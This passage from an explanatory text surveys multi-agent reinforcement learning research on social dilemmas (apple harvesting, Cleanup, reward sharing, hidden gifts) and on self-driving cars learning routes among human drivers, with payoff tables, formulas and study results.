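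Wolfe and Plotkin found a similar weakness in large populations. They took 250 agents all playing generous tit-for-tat and raised each agent's forgiveness by one millionth. This put everyone's reciprocity just below 0.5, so cooperating no longer raised an agent's payoff. With equal learning rates, the agents became less cooperative together and eventually stopped forgiving. With varied rates, the slow learners kept a high $p$ and the population recovered. The researchers then changed the strategies of random numbers of agents by random amounts, in 500 simulations for each kind of population. The populations with varied rates always recovered their high $p$, and those with equal rates never did.

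Agents playing generous tit-for-tat lose nothing by changing their strategy, whereas a hunter loses by abandoning stag when all the others hunt it. The population may therefore still need its slow learners long after everyone has started cooperating.

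## When does learning what is best for each agent hurt the group?

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is a single action that every agent already knows how to take. Sharing a fishing ground is harder, because the crews must learn how to fish, how much to leave and how to respond to boats that take too much. Researchers study such problems in simulated worlds where agents move around, collect things and get in each other's way. Learning can leave these groups worse off than when they started, either because the agents' rewards conflict or because the agents fail to find a behaviour that would have benefited them all.

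### Temptation and fear

Suppose two agents can each cooperate or defect. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call the game a social dilemma if it meets these conditions:

- R > P, so both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
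- R > S, so cooperating is better with a cooperator than with a defector.
- 2R > T + S, so mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken (a hawk-dove game) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

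The two motives need different remedies. Being sure that the other player will cooperate removes any reason to defect in Stag Hunt, but creates one in Chicken, where defecting against a cooperator yields a payoff of 4.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

In a game that lasts many steps, cooperation is a property of a whole policy, so researchers can't read the four payoffs off a table. Leibo and colleagues instead measured the payoffs using policies that agents had learned.

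In their Gathering game, two agents collect apples, which give a reward of 1 each and grow back after a fixed delay. Each agent can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent for a while. A hit earns no reward, but removing the other agent leaves the shooter alone with the apples. The researchers trained independent learners for 40 million steps in many versions of the game. The agents learned to fire more often when apples grew back slowly or when hits removed a rival for longer. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, the agents stayed peaceful because they gained nothing by removing a rival.

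The researchers then treated policies from the plentiful, low-conflict versions as cooperators and policies from the scarce, high-conflict versions as defectors. They paired these policies in each version of the game and averaged the rewards to get R, S, T and P for that version. Most versions that met the conditions for a social dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas. Greed was present because an aggressive agent could remove a peaceful one and take all the apples. Fear was present because two aggressive agents kept removing each other, so each got some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one got none.

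In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both wolves are that close. The wolves hunted together more often when this bonus or the distance was larger. Some pairs met first and then hunted, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner. Each of the three games in the table matched the measured payoffs under some settings.

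Gathering and Wolfpack can therefore have the same kind of payoffs, but learning in them works differently. Agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Defecting in Gathering involves aiming at a moving rival, which is harder than picking apples. Cooperating in Wolfpack involves coordinating a joint hunt, which is harder than hunting alone. In each game, the larger networks were better at learning the harder behaviour, whether or not it helped the group. Giving more weight to future rewards increased defection in both games, in Gathering probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later. So patience doesn't always favour cooperation the way it does between agents that play tit-for-tat.

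### Sharing a harvest

Agents can also harm each other without attacking, by using up something they share. Suppose taking the last apple in a patch gives an agent one apple but prevents 4.5 from growing later, a loss spread equally over the group's members. An agent on its own would lose 4.5 apples, so it should leave the last one. In a group of four, each member loses about 1.13, which is still more than the agent gains. In a group of five, each loses only 0.9, so the agent gains by taking the apple, although the group ends up 3.5 apples worse off.

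Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, built a game like this for twelve independent learners. At each step, an empty spot has a 10% chance of growing an apple if more than four apples are nearby, a 1% chance if one or two are, and no chance if none are. A single learner on a small map learned to harvest sustainably.

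For about 900 episodes the twelve learners were clumsy, and enough apples survived to keep the harvest high. Then they became efficient and stripped the map of apples about halfway through each episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. After about 1,500 episodes the harvest began to recover, and it eventually rose slightly above its original level.

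The recovery came from conflict between the agents, which learned to use a beam that removed a rival for 25 steps. With fewer agents harvesting at any moment, the apples had time to grow back. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the end of the episode. *Gossip Agents* (2026), which uses a similar game, likewise attributes the sustainable harvest to exclusion rather than voluntary restraint.

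In another test, only one of the twelve agents could fire. That agent kept the others out of a small territory, harvested there sustainably and got more reward than they did, while the others stripped most of the remaining map. When all agents could fire, rewards were most unequal on maps with walled areas with a single entrance, because the first agent to learn to guard an area could keep most of the apples there for itself.

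Perolat and colleagues also compared groups with different numbers of agents that used the beam. Late in training, an agent always got more reward by using it, so the equilibrium was for every agent to use it. By then the group had escaped the worst outcome, but its total harvest was highest when seven agents did not use the beam.

### Guilt and envy

One way to change what selfish learners do is to make them care how their rewards compare with those of others. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, tried this in groups of five. If agent $i$ earns $r_i$ in a group of $N$, it learns from the adjusted reward

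$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0)$$

The $\alpha$ term lowers an agent's reward when it is behind, and the $\beta$ term lowers it when the agent is ahead. The researchers compare these to envy and guilt, respectively. In games with many steps, the comparison between agents uses a running total in which rewards count less as they get older.

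They tested two games, Harvest and Cleanup, and ordinary learners did badly in both. Harvest is much like Perolat's game, except that the beam takes 50 points from its target and 1 from the agent that fires it. Cleanup is the full version of the orchard-and-river game from the previous section, with the same beam as Harvest.

In Harvest, one envious agent in five was enough to make the harvest sustainable. With an $\alpha$ of 5, which gave the best results, a co-player that is 10 apples ahead lowers an envious agent's adjusted reward by 12.5, so giving up 1 reward to fine that co-player is worthwhile. The fines discouraged overharvesting but took away a large part of what the group gained. Guilt helped only a little, even when all five agents had it.

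In Cleanup, guilt led agents to cooperate, but envy didn't. In groups of five guilty agents, two cleaned consistently and the total reward rose a lot. Clearing waste grows apples for others, so it directly reduces a guilty agent's lead. Fining an agent can stop it from doing something, but the agent doesn't learn how to clean from being fined. Guilt also had to be common in the group, because selfish agents could exploit a guilty minority. The number of guilty or envious agents needed to change a group therefore depends on whether they can influence the others or must do the work themselves.

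The researchers then delayed the guilt or envy signal, and its benefit disappeared. When an ordinary learner takes an apple, the damage appears many steps later, which makes it hard to connect the two. Guilt and envy penalize the agent at about the time of the harmful action. They change both what the agents are rewarded for and how easily they can learn the consequences of their actions.

### Mixed concern for others

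People in real groups care about others to different degrees. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or a version of Harvest. Each agent had a target for how rewards should be divided, expressed as an angle. A target of 0° means the agent gets all the reward, 45° means it gets the same as the others' average, and 90° means the others get everything. Each agent received its normal reward minus a penalty for missing its target.

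In this table, an equality score of 1 means that all agents earn the same.

| Population | Harvest total | Harvest equality | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

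Populations of pure altruists earned a lot in total but divided it very unequally. Some agents have to eat the apples even when every agent is trained to benefit the others, so most learned to serve the group while a few specialised in collecting the reward. The typical agent did better in mixed populations, where the median reward averaged 27.8 in Harvest and 14.4 in Cleanup, compared with 15.8 and 4.2 in uniform ones.

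McKee and colleagues credit the variety of preferences, but their comparison doesn't isolate its effect. They trained no uniform population at 75°, so the strong Cleanup result there could come from the high average concern alone. At 45°, where they trained both uniform and mixed populations, the difference was small compared with the variation between populations. Among mixed populations in Harvest, a wider spread of preferences seemed to raise the median reward slightly when average concern was high, but they found no clear effect in Cleanup. The evidence is therefore stronger for a high average level of concern than for variety.

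Comparing rewards can also backfire if agents aren't alike. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gave five Harvest agents a reward of 0.5 per apple and five others 1.5. With guilt and envy, the low-reward agents fell so far behind that they learned to stop moving, and the others took the remaining apples. With a target angle of 45°, the low-reward agents learned to fire at the high-reward ones in particular, which narrowed the gap. The researchers then compared each agent's recent reward with its own highest and lowest so far, and gave more weight to social concern in agents with more influence. Both types cooperated more after these changes.

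### How much reward must agents exchange?

Selfish agents might not accept a designer's idea of guilt, but they could agree to exchange part of what they earn. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, calculate how much they would need to exchange. Each of $n$ agents keeps a share $s$ of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so its new reward is

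$$R_i' = sR_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}R_j$$

The *self-interest level* is the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep if cooperation is to be the better choice for each of them, whatever the others do. The remainder is the smallest share they must exchange to align individual and group interests. For the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent's reward after the exchange is as follows:

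| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | 4(1 − s) |
| **Agent defects** | 4s | 1 |

If the co-player cooperates, an agent gets 3 by cooperating and 4s by defecting, where s is the share of its own reward that it keeps. If the co-player defects, the agent gets 4 − 4s by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases when s is below 0.75, which means each agent gives away more than a quarter of its reward. At s = 0.7, for example, cooperating gives 3 instead of 2.8 with a cooperator, and 1.2 instead of 1 with a defector. Giving away this much also removes mutual defection as an equilibrium, whereas repeating the game does not.

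In larger games, researchers can't list all the policies, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated the self-interest level by training agents. They used three games from Melting Pot, a collection of test games for groups of agents. They first trained selfish learners, starting with one agent and gradually adding more. They then lowered s in stages until the group's reward was about as high as it got at any value of s. Starting with selfish policies made the test demanding, because the agents had to unlearn behavior that had previously been rewarded.

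| Game | Agents | Self-interest level | Value of own reward relative to one co-player's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 0.75 | 3 times |
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.29 to 0.33 | 2.5 to 3 times |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0.25 to 0.29 | 2 to 2.5 times |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | Not a social dilemma | – |

The last column, calculated from the formula, makes it easier to compare groups of different sizes. An agent in a group of seven splits what it gives away among six others, so it must give away much more than an agent in a pair to put the same weight on each of them. By this measure, Commons Harvest is only slightly harder than the prisoner's dilemma, despite the large gap between their values of 0.3 and 0.75.

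When agents did not exchange rewards, Commons Harvest went well with two to four agents and collapsed with five to seven. In the group of seven, the average total was 295 when agents kept a third of their own rewards and 540 when they kept 29%. In one Clean Up group, three selfish agents cleaned the river until apples appeared, then left to eat them. After they began exchanging rewards, one of the three cleaned full-time, picking no apples and receiving only a share of the rewards from what the others picked.

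In Externality Mushrooms, a red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2, split equally among all five agents. Eating either colour makes more of that colour grow. An agent that eats green instead of red gets 0.6 less at first, but gains over time because its co-players eat the extra green mushrooms too. Selfish agents should therefore choose green, so the game isn't a social dilemma, although it looked like one. Learners that started in a full group ate almost only red, and exchanging rewards didn't raise the total reward. Learners that started alone, when a green mushroom gave them the full 2, kept eating green as others joined.

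### When a common reward is not enough

The conflict between agent and group disappears when no agent can gain by lowering the group's total reward. In Gathering, plentiful apples removed the reason to attack. In the commons game, an agent with its own territory was itself harmed if it overharvested. Agents can also exchange rewards to make their interests identical. If each of $n$ agents keeps 1/n of its reward and gives 1/n to each of the others, they all receive the same amount.

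Agents that share a common reward may still fail to coordinate, as in the climbing and penalty games. A common reward also makes it harder for agents to tell which of them earned it. Rewarding each agent for its own effect on the others would reduce this problem. Even with fully shared rewards, seven agents in Commons Harvest together collected less than a single agent alone. Willis and colleagues note that the seven would have earned more if six had stood in an empty corner.

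*The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards) gives a clearer example. Two agents share a small grid with one key and two locked doors. An agent gets a reward of 0.5 for opening its own door, and each agent gets another 1 when both doors are open. After using the key, an agent therefore loses nothing by dropping it for the other and may gain 1. But agents see only the squares around them, so one that finds the key can't tell whether its partner left it there.

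Malenfant and Richards tested nine learning methods, several of them designed for teams with shared rewards. With all nine, the trained agents ended up opening both doors less often than agents that acted at random. Some teams almost stopped dropping the key. Dropping it helps only if the partner has learned to find and use it, and early in training the partner usually hasn't. An agent that drops the key before opening its own door also loses its individual reward.

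Telling agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key didn't help. When agents could see their own last action, one of the simplest methods began to open both doors far more often than chance. The three team methods tested in the same way still failed. The partner's gift was as hidden as before, so the main obstacle for the successful agents had probably been connecting their own gift with a much later reward.

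The successful method was still unreliable, but its results became steadier when the researchers added a correction for how the collective reward changes as the partner learns, which each agent could estimate from its own policy. Two versions of LOLA, the learning-aware method from the prisoner's dilemma, also solved the task but varied more during training.

### Weak learners or bad incentives?

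Learners can fail even when their interests agree, so their failures in social dilemmas may also come from weak learning, which better algorithms would fix. Changing the rewards and the training separately can test this. In Commons Harvest and Clean Up, the same algorithm that had produced selfish behaviour produced cooperation after agents exchanged rewards, so it was capable of learning to cooperate. In Externality Mushrooms and with the single key, changing only the training raised rewards, so weak learning was to blame there.

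Changing the rewards is an imperfect test because it can also make a good policy easier to find, as Hughes and colleagues' delayed signals showed. Testing trained policies against each other avoids this problem. In Commons Harvest, Willis and colleagues combined different numbers of cooperative and selfish policies. The selfish policy earned more no matter how many co-players cooperated, while each additional cooperator raised the group's total. Those incentives exist regardless of how the agents learned.

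But such tests cover only the policies that researchers include. A policy that responds to overharvesting might make restraint worthwhile, as reciprocity does in the prisoner's dilemma. Garrido-Merchán argues that a cooperation rate alone can't measure an algorithm's quality, because the discount factor and the available policies determine whether cooperation is an equilibrium. Suppose two agents repeat the prisoner's dilemma above and cooperate until one defects, after which both defect forever. A defector gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in every later round, so these strategies form an equilibrium only if the discount factor is at least one third. An agent without memory can't use such a policy, so its defection doesn't show that it learned poorly. In Wolfe and Plotkin's populations, by contrast, the payoffs allowed cooperation, and whether learners reached it depended on how much their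 learning rates varied.

More capable learners can do worse as a group, so weak learning is not the only problem. Perolat's agents collected fewer apples as they became better at finding them, and larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering. Today's language models are far more capable than either, yet *OpenSocialJax* (2026) found that no current frontier model fully resolved its clean-up or harvest dilemma. One agent in that study wrote that it could rely on others to clean while it harvested. Weak learning may have contributed along with this incentive to free-ride, since the agents saw only their own rewards and could overlook how much the cleaning had added to them.

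When one designer controls every agent, better results for the group also don't show that the conflict between individual and group interests is gone. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) searches for a single program that all agents in a game will run, and notes that the resulting cooperation is not an equilibrium between self-interested agents. An agent free to switch programs might do better by exploiting the others.

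The same difficulty applies to learning algorithms. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) studies rules in which each player learns only from its own actions and rewards. Some of these rules lead the group to the highest total reward if everyone follows them, but a single player can exploit the others by switching to a different rule. The paper proves that any rule of this kind that guarantees the highest total gives some player a reason to abandon it. A better algorithm can therefore solve a social dilemma only if something else keeps the agents using it, or if they learn from more than their own rewards.

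## What happens when self-driving cars learn routes among human drivers?

Each driver who joins a busy road slows everyone else on it, but usually cares only about their own journey. If self-driving cars that learn their routes replace some human drivers, the effect on traffic depends on what rewards the cars receive, how many there are, and whether they learn good routes.

### Pigou's two roads

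A standard example, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, has two roads between the same two towns. The first road always takes an hour. The second takes $x$ hours when a share $x$ of the drivers uses it, so it is never slower than the first. Selfish drivers therefore all take the second road, and everyone needs an hour. If half the drivers took the first road, that half would still need an hour, but the other half would need 30 minutes. The average would be 45 minutes, the lowest possible. The price of anarchy, which is the ratio of the average time in the worst equilibrium to the lowest possible average, is 60/45, or 4/3.

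Now suppose a planner controls a share $m$ of the cars, up to one half, and sends them all down the first road for the common good. The other drivers still prefer the second road, which now takes $1 - m$ hours. The average travel time in hours is

$$m + (1-m)^2$$

This is 0.8125 when $m$ is 0.25 and 0.75 when $m$ is 0.5. The table gives the times in minutes.

| Share routed for the common good | Routed cars | Other cars | Average |
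|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 60 | 60 |
| 10% | 60 | 54 | 54.6 |
| 25% | 60 | 45 | 48.75 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 45 |

The selfish drivers get all of the benefit, while the routed cars still take an hour. Replacing selfish humans with selfish learning cars would change nothing, however well the cars learned, because taking the second road would still be a best response.

Human drivers can also cancel out the planner's efforts. Suppose the first road takes only 36 minutes. Selfish drivers then spread out until both roads take 36 minutes, with 40% of them on the first. If the planner sends 25% of the cars down the first road, human drivers move to the second until both roads take 36 minutes again, so the average doesn't change. The planner can lower the average only by controlling more than 40% of the cars. With 50%, the average falls to 33 minutes.

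*Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) notes that a partly altruistic population does worse than an entirely selfish one in some networks, but proves that adding altruists always helps in certain networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side. A planner routing autonomous cars can also account for how human drivers react. Kolarich and Mehr proved in *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks* (2022) that one way of doing this lowers an upper bound on the price of anarchy.

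Ideal routing seems to save less time on real road networks than on Pigou's. *Traffic Optimization For a Mixture of Self-interested and Compliant Agents* (Sharon, Albert and colleagues, 2017) compared selfish and ideal routing in models of six American road networks. Ideal routing reduced total travel time by 1.75% to 5.09%, so the price of anarchy was about 1.02 to 1.05. A planner had to control 13% of the traffic in Sioux Falls and 53% in the Chicago region to achieve the full reduction.

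### Ten learning cars among 22 drivers

These calculations assume that every selfish driver already knows the best route. *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether learning cars would find it. In the paper's simulation, 22 drivers commute every day by one of two roads. Drivers on the shorter road must give way to those on the slightly longer one where the roads meet.

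Like the stag hunt, this network has a good equilibrium and a bad one. The average trip takes 53.1 seconds if everyone uses the shorter road and 65.9 seconds if everyone uses the longer one. In both cases, a driver who switches roads alone arrives later. The researchers gave the human drivers 200 simulated days to settle into one equilibrium, then replaced some of them with self-driving cars that drove the same way but learned which route to take.

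A single learning car soon found the right road with every algorithm tested. With ten learning cars, five of the seven algorithms failed, and their cars still chose between the roads almost at random after about 8,000 days. Some algorithms began to fail with only three to five learning cars. The two that succeeded with ten cars were versions of PPO, the neural-network method from the pricing experiments, and they needed about 6,000 days, or more than 16 years of daily commuting, to settle in the good equilibrium.

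The table shows the average trip in seconds for all 22 drivers after training.

| | Start on the shorter road | Same, but humans adapt | Start on the longer road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 53.1 | – | 65.9 |
| PPO with a shared critic | 54.0 | 72.3 | 65.9 |
| PPO, each car learning alone | 57.4 | 70.1 | 65.9 |
| Five other algorithms | 67.0 to 71.8 | 65.6 to 72.2 | 68.5 to 71.3 |

In the middle column, human drivers could respond to the cars by changing roads. Even with the two successful algorithms, traffic then left the good equilibrium, and the average trip took longer than if everyone had used the longer road. The priority rule is probably the cause. While the cars experiment, some use the priority road and delay drivers on the shorter one, which gives those drivers a reason to leave it too.

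Failed learning doesn't always hurt the human drivers. When everyone started on the longer road, the five unsuccessful algorithms sent many cars back to the shorter one. Those cars had to give way, and the learning cars' average trip time rose from about 70 seconds to about 80. The human drivers had more room on the priority road, and their average fell from about 62.5 seconds to 61.

The pricing firms could practice in a simulator, but Psarou and colleagues argue that cars would have to do some of their thousands of days of practice on real roads, because today's simulators don't predict human route choices well enough.

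### Larger networks

In *URB*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) tested four algorithms on three real road networks, two in France and one in Ingolstadt, Germany. They replaced 40% of the human drivers with learning cars and trained the cars for 6,000 days. For comparison, they also had the cars choose routes at random or always take the route that would be quickest on empty roads. The table shows average trip times in minutes for the best of three runs.

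| Network | Drivers | All drivers, before | Cars, best algorithm | Cars, simple rule | Cars, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Arnoult | 222 | 3.15 | 3.12 | 3.01 | 3.58 |
| Provins | 523 | 2.80 | 2.92 | 2.76 | 3.04 |
| Ingolstadt | 1,035 | 4.21 | 4.55 | 4.37 | 4.81 |

The simple rule beat every learning algorithm in every network, so the cars had failed to learn better routes that were available. Human drivers' trips got longer in every network, whichever algorithm the cars used.

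Selfish cars did learn well in a later study, *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026), which trained them for 10,000 days with another algorithm, REINFORCE. In Ingolstadt, with 40% learning cars, the cars' travel times fell by 3.74% while those of human drivers rose by 1.66%, and total travel time fell by 0.50%. The cars could improve on the humans they replaced because the simulated humans choose partly at random and so don't always take the quickest route. The remaining humans could not respond because the researchers had stopped them from learning when the cars arrived.

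Learning cars' advantage over human drivers also depends on how many learning cars there are. In *RouteRL*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) simulated Manhattan traffic and found that learning cars arrived sooner than human drivers under every reward they tried. But the ratio of human drivers' travel time to learning cars' travel time shrank when the cars' share rose from 12.5% to 20%. We would expect this if the cars were filling up routes that humans had underused, although the ratio would also shrink if human drivers' trips got faster.

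### Selfish, altruistic and malicious cars

Researchers can also change what the self-driving cars try to achieve, rather than how many there are. Akman, Psarou and colleagues did this in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (2025), using a simulation of Csömör, a small Hungarian town. After 1,000 days with 1,200 human drivers, they replaced 377 of the drivers with self-driving cars that used Q-learning with neural networks. Only the self-driving cars learned for the next 3,000 days, and then both groups learned for another 2,000.

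The researchers tested six rewards. The table shows how four of them changed travel times compared with human drivers alone. Negative numbers mean faster trips.

| What the cars try to do | Cars | Humans | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish: shorten their own trips | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Social: shorten their own trips and the average trip | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Altruistic: shorten the average trip | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
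| Malicious: lengthen human drivers' trips | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

Altruistic cars did much worse than selfish ones at shortening the average trip, which was the altruists' own goal. They would have done better if they had chosen the same routes as the selfish cars, so their reward didn't rule out a better result. As with the common rewards in the resource-sharing games, each car probably couldn't tell how much its own choice had helped.

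The effect of a reward also depends on the road network. Malicious cars in Csömör slowed humans down but greatly increased their own travel times. In the *RouteRL* simulation of Cologne, where malicious cars replaced 40 of the 100 drivers, they delayed the humans and also arrived sooner.

### Charging a car for the delay it causes

An altruistic car would learn more easily if its reward showed only its own effect on the group. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, designed such a reward, now usually called a *difference reward*. They called it the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what the world would be like if he had never been born. If $G(a)$ is the group's total reward when the agents take the joint action $a$, agent $i$ receives

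$$D_i = G(a) - G(a_{-i})$$

where $a_{-i}$ is the same joint action with agent $i$ removed. The second term doesn't depend on what agent $i$ does. If the agent changes its action while the others keep theirs, its own reward therefore changes by exactly as much as the group's total.

In traffic, the group's total reward is minus everyone's total travel time. Removing a car removes its own travel time and the delay it causes others. The difference reward therefore penalizes a car for both, and economists call their sum the car's *marginal cost*.

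Suppose 100 cars use Pigou's original roads, so each car on the second road adds 0.6 minutes to the trip of every car there. If 60 cars use the second road, each takes 36 minutes and delays the other 59 by a total of 35.4 minutes. Its charge is 71.4 minutes, compared with 60 on the first road, where a car delays nobody, so cars should leave the second road. With 50 cars on each road, the charge on the second is 59.4 minutes, and a car that joined from the first would face a charge of 60.6 minutes. No car gains by switching, so the best split is now an equilibrium.

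The same example shows why a difference reward is easier to learn from than a shared one. If ten of the 60 cars move to the first road on the same day, the group's total travel time falls by 60 minutes. A shared reward credits each of the other 50 cars with the whole improvement, whatever that car did. Under the difference reward, the penalty falls by only 12 minutes for a car that stays on the second road and doesn't change for a car already on the first.

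Wolpert and Tumer tested an approximate version of this reward on simulated data networks, where routers learned where to send packets. When each router instead chose the lowest-cost path for its own packets, costs were up to 32% higher. Some of these networks had Braess's paradox, in which adding a link raises everyone's cost. In their road example, six travellers divide evenly between two highways, and each has a cost of 83. After a low-cost road opens between the highways, selfish travellers use it until each has a cost of 92. Routers trained with the new reward almost always avoided the paradox.

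### Does the charge help learning cars?

Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, again used the network with 22 drivers. Everyone began on the shorter road, and then ten learning cars replaced human drivers. Some cars tried only to shorten their own trips, while others were also penalized for delaying other learning cars. The table gives average trip times in seconds after a few hundred days of training.

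| Algorithm | Selfish cars | Humans with selfish cars | Charged cars | Humans with charged cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB, which favours roads it has tried less often | 65.7 | 65.1 | 57.9 | 51.7 |
| PPO with a shared critic | 62.0 | 64.4 | 57.8 | 51.9 |
| Q-learning with neural networks | 64.1 | 70.3 | 56.8 | 50.9 |

The charge helped both groups with every algorithm. Human drivers gained more, even though the charge didn't count delays to them. Including those delays in the charge gave similar results.

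This network had no conflict between selfish cars and the common good for the charge to solve. The researchers checked all 1,024 combinations of the ten cars' choices and found only one equilibrium for selfish cars, with all ten on the shorter road, which is also the best outcome for the group. (The bad equilibrium disappeared because the 12 remaining humans kept using the shorter road.) The price of anarchy was therefore 1, and the whole loss came from learning. The earlier study suggests that selfish cars using PPO would have reached the same outcome with much more training.

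The charge made good choices easier to learn, as the guilt signals did in the Cleanup game. It was also so strong that a car lost more reward for delaying one other car by a few seconds than for its own trip of about a minute. These cars were therefore close to altruists, but unlike the altruists in Csömör, they could detect how much difference their own choices made.

The benefit was much smaller in St. Arnoult, where selfish routing is not best for the group. With ten learning cars among 111 drivers, a penalty for delaying any driver reduced total travel time from 27,494 to 27,489 seconds, or 0.02%, which is less than the variation between runs.

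The 2026 study by Psarou and colleagues better tests whether making self-driving cars count the delay they cause can reduce a real conflict with human drivers. In Ingolstadt, its selfish cars made human drivers' trips 1.66% longer. When the cars also counted a tenth of the delay they caused, the increase was 1.06%, and total travel time fell by 0.88% instead of 0.50%. The researchers report that the cars benefited too, but their improvement rose only from 3.74% to 3.79%, a much smaller difference than the variation of about 0.7 percentage points between runs.

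Results got worse when the cars gave more weight to the delay they caused others. When they counted a fifth of that delay, total travel time fell by only about 0.4%, less than with selfish cars. In Provins, results worsened when the cars counted all of it. In theory, counting all of it should be ideal, because a car's reward then changes by exactly as much as the group's total. On Pigou's roads, cars that counted a tenth of the delay would bring the average down only to 55 minutes, while cars that counted all of it would bring the average down to 45. In the simulations, the learning probably failed. Removing one car can slightly change hundreds of other trips, and the more weight a car gives to those changes, the more this noise affects what it learns.

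### The cost of finding out who delays whom

To calculate a car's charge, the researchers simulate the same day again without that car. With 414 learning cars and 10,000 days of training, this takes 4.14 million extra simulations. Psarou and colleagues therefore tried charging only the 40% of cars whose route choices seemed to affect total travel time most. This kept about two thirds of the benefit to human drivers and cut the number of extra simulations by about 40%, even after counting the 800,000 used to identify these cars.

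But the charged cars did worse than the others. Their travel times fell by 3.3%, compared with 4.1% for the cars that remained selfish. When the researchers charged only the 10% of cars with the most influence, those cars' travel times rose by 0.2%, while the selfish cars' fell by 4.2%. Passengers would therefore have a reason to choose a selfish car, as they would on Pigou's roads. A fleet's designer can impose the charge, but independent owners might need compensation, such as a share of what others gain.

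### From small networks to cities

The small networks are good for studying why learning fails, because researchers can check every combination of choices. They are less useful for predicting how much time a city would gain or lose. Even in the larger simulations, each driver leaves at the same time every day and chooses once among three or four fixed routes. In real networks, the number of possible routes for a single trip can reach $10^{40}$. Real drivers also change their plans, and several competing fleets may learn at once. Most of the simulations don't let human drivers adapt, although letting them adapt reversed the results for the best algorithms in the 22-driver network. One research group in Kraków ran all of these experiments with learning cars, using the same traffic simulator, so other groups still need to check the results.

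Sharon and colleagues studied networks closer to the size of real cities and estimated that ideal routing would save 2% to 5% of travel time, though their calculations leave out learning. In the tests by Akman and colleagues, even the best algorithm made the average trip in Ingolstadt 3.6% longer across all drivers. A city could therefore lose about as much time to cars that learn badly as it could gain from routing every car perfectly.

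## Does a learned strategy still work when the other agents are replaced?

In the traffic experiments, researchers tested the learning cars among the same drivers the cars had trained with. On a real road, the other drivers change from day to day and may include another company's cars. A best response to one set of agents may be a poor response to another, even if all the agents have the same goal.

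### Two signals

Suppose one player sees either a cat or a dog and shows a red or a green light. The other player sees only the light and names the animal. Both players score 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Red can mean cat and green dog, or the other way round. Both conventions are equilibria and group optima, so a pair that trains together will settle on one of them, largely by luck, and score 1 in every round.

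If we train many pairs separately and then swap their partners, half of the new pairs happen to share a convention and still score 1, while the other half get every answer wrong. The average score is 0.5, the same as if the second player ignored the light and guessed. With five animals and five colours, there are 120 possible conventions, and players who weren't trained together name the right animal only 20% of the time on average.

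A policy can also fail with a new partner even when the players need no convention. Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, describe a game in which the first player presses one of several buttons, and each button lights one of two bulbs. For every button, an odd-numbered bulb means one animal and an even-numbered bulb means the other, so the second player could always identify the animal. But when the researchers trained ten pairs with Q-learning and swapped partners, the new pairs did badly, because each second player had learned only about the bulbs its own partner used. A second player trained with random button presses scored perfectly with every partner.

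More varied practice can prepare an agent for unfamiliar situations like these, but it can't tell two strangers whether red means cat.

### Swapping partners

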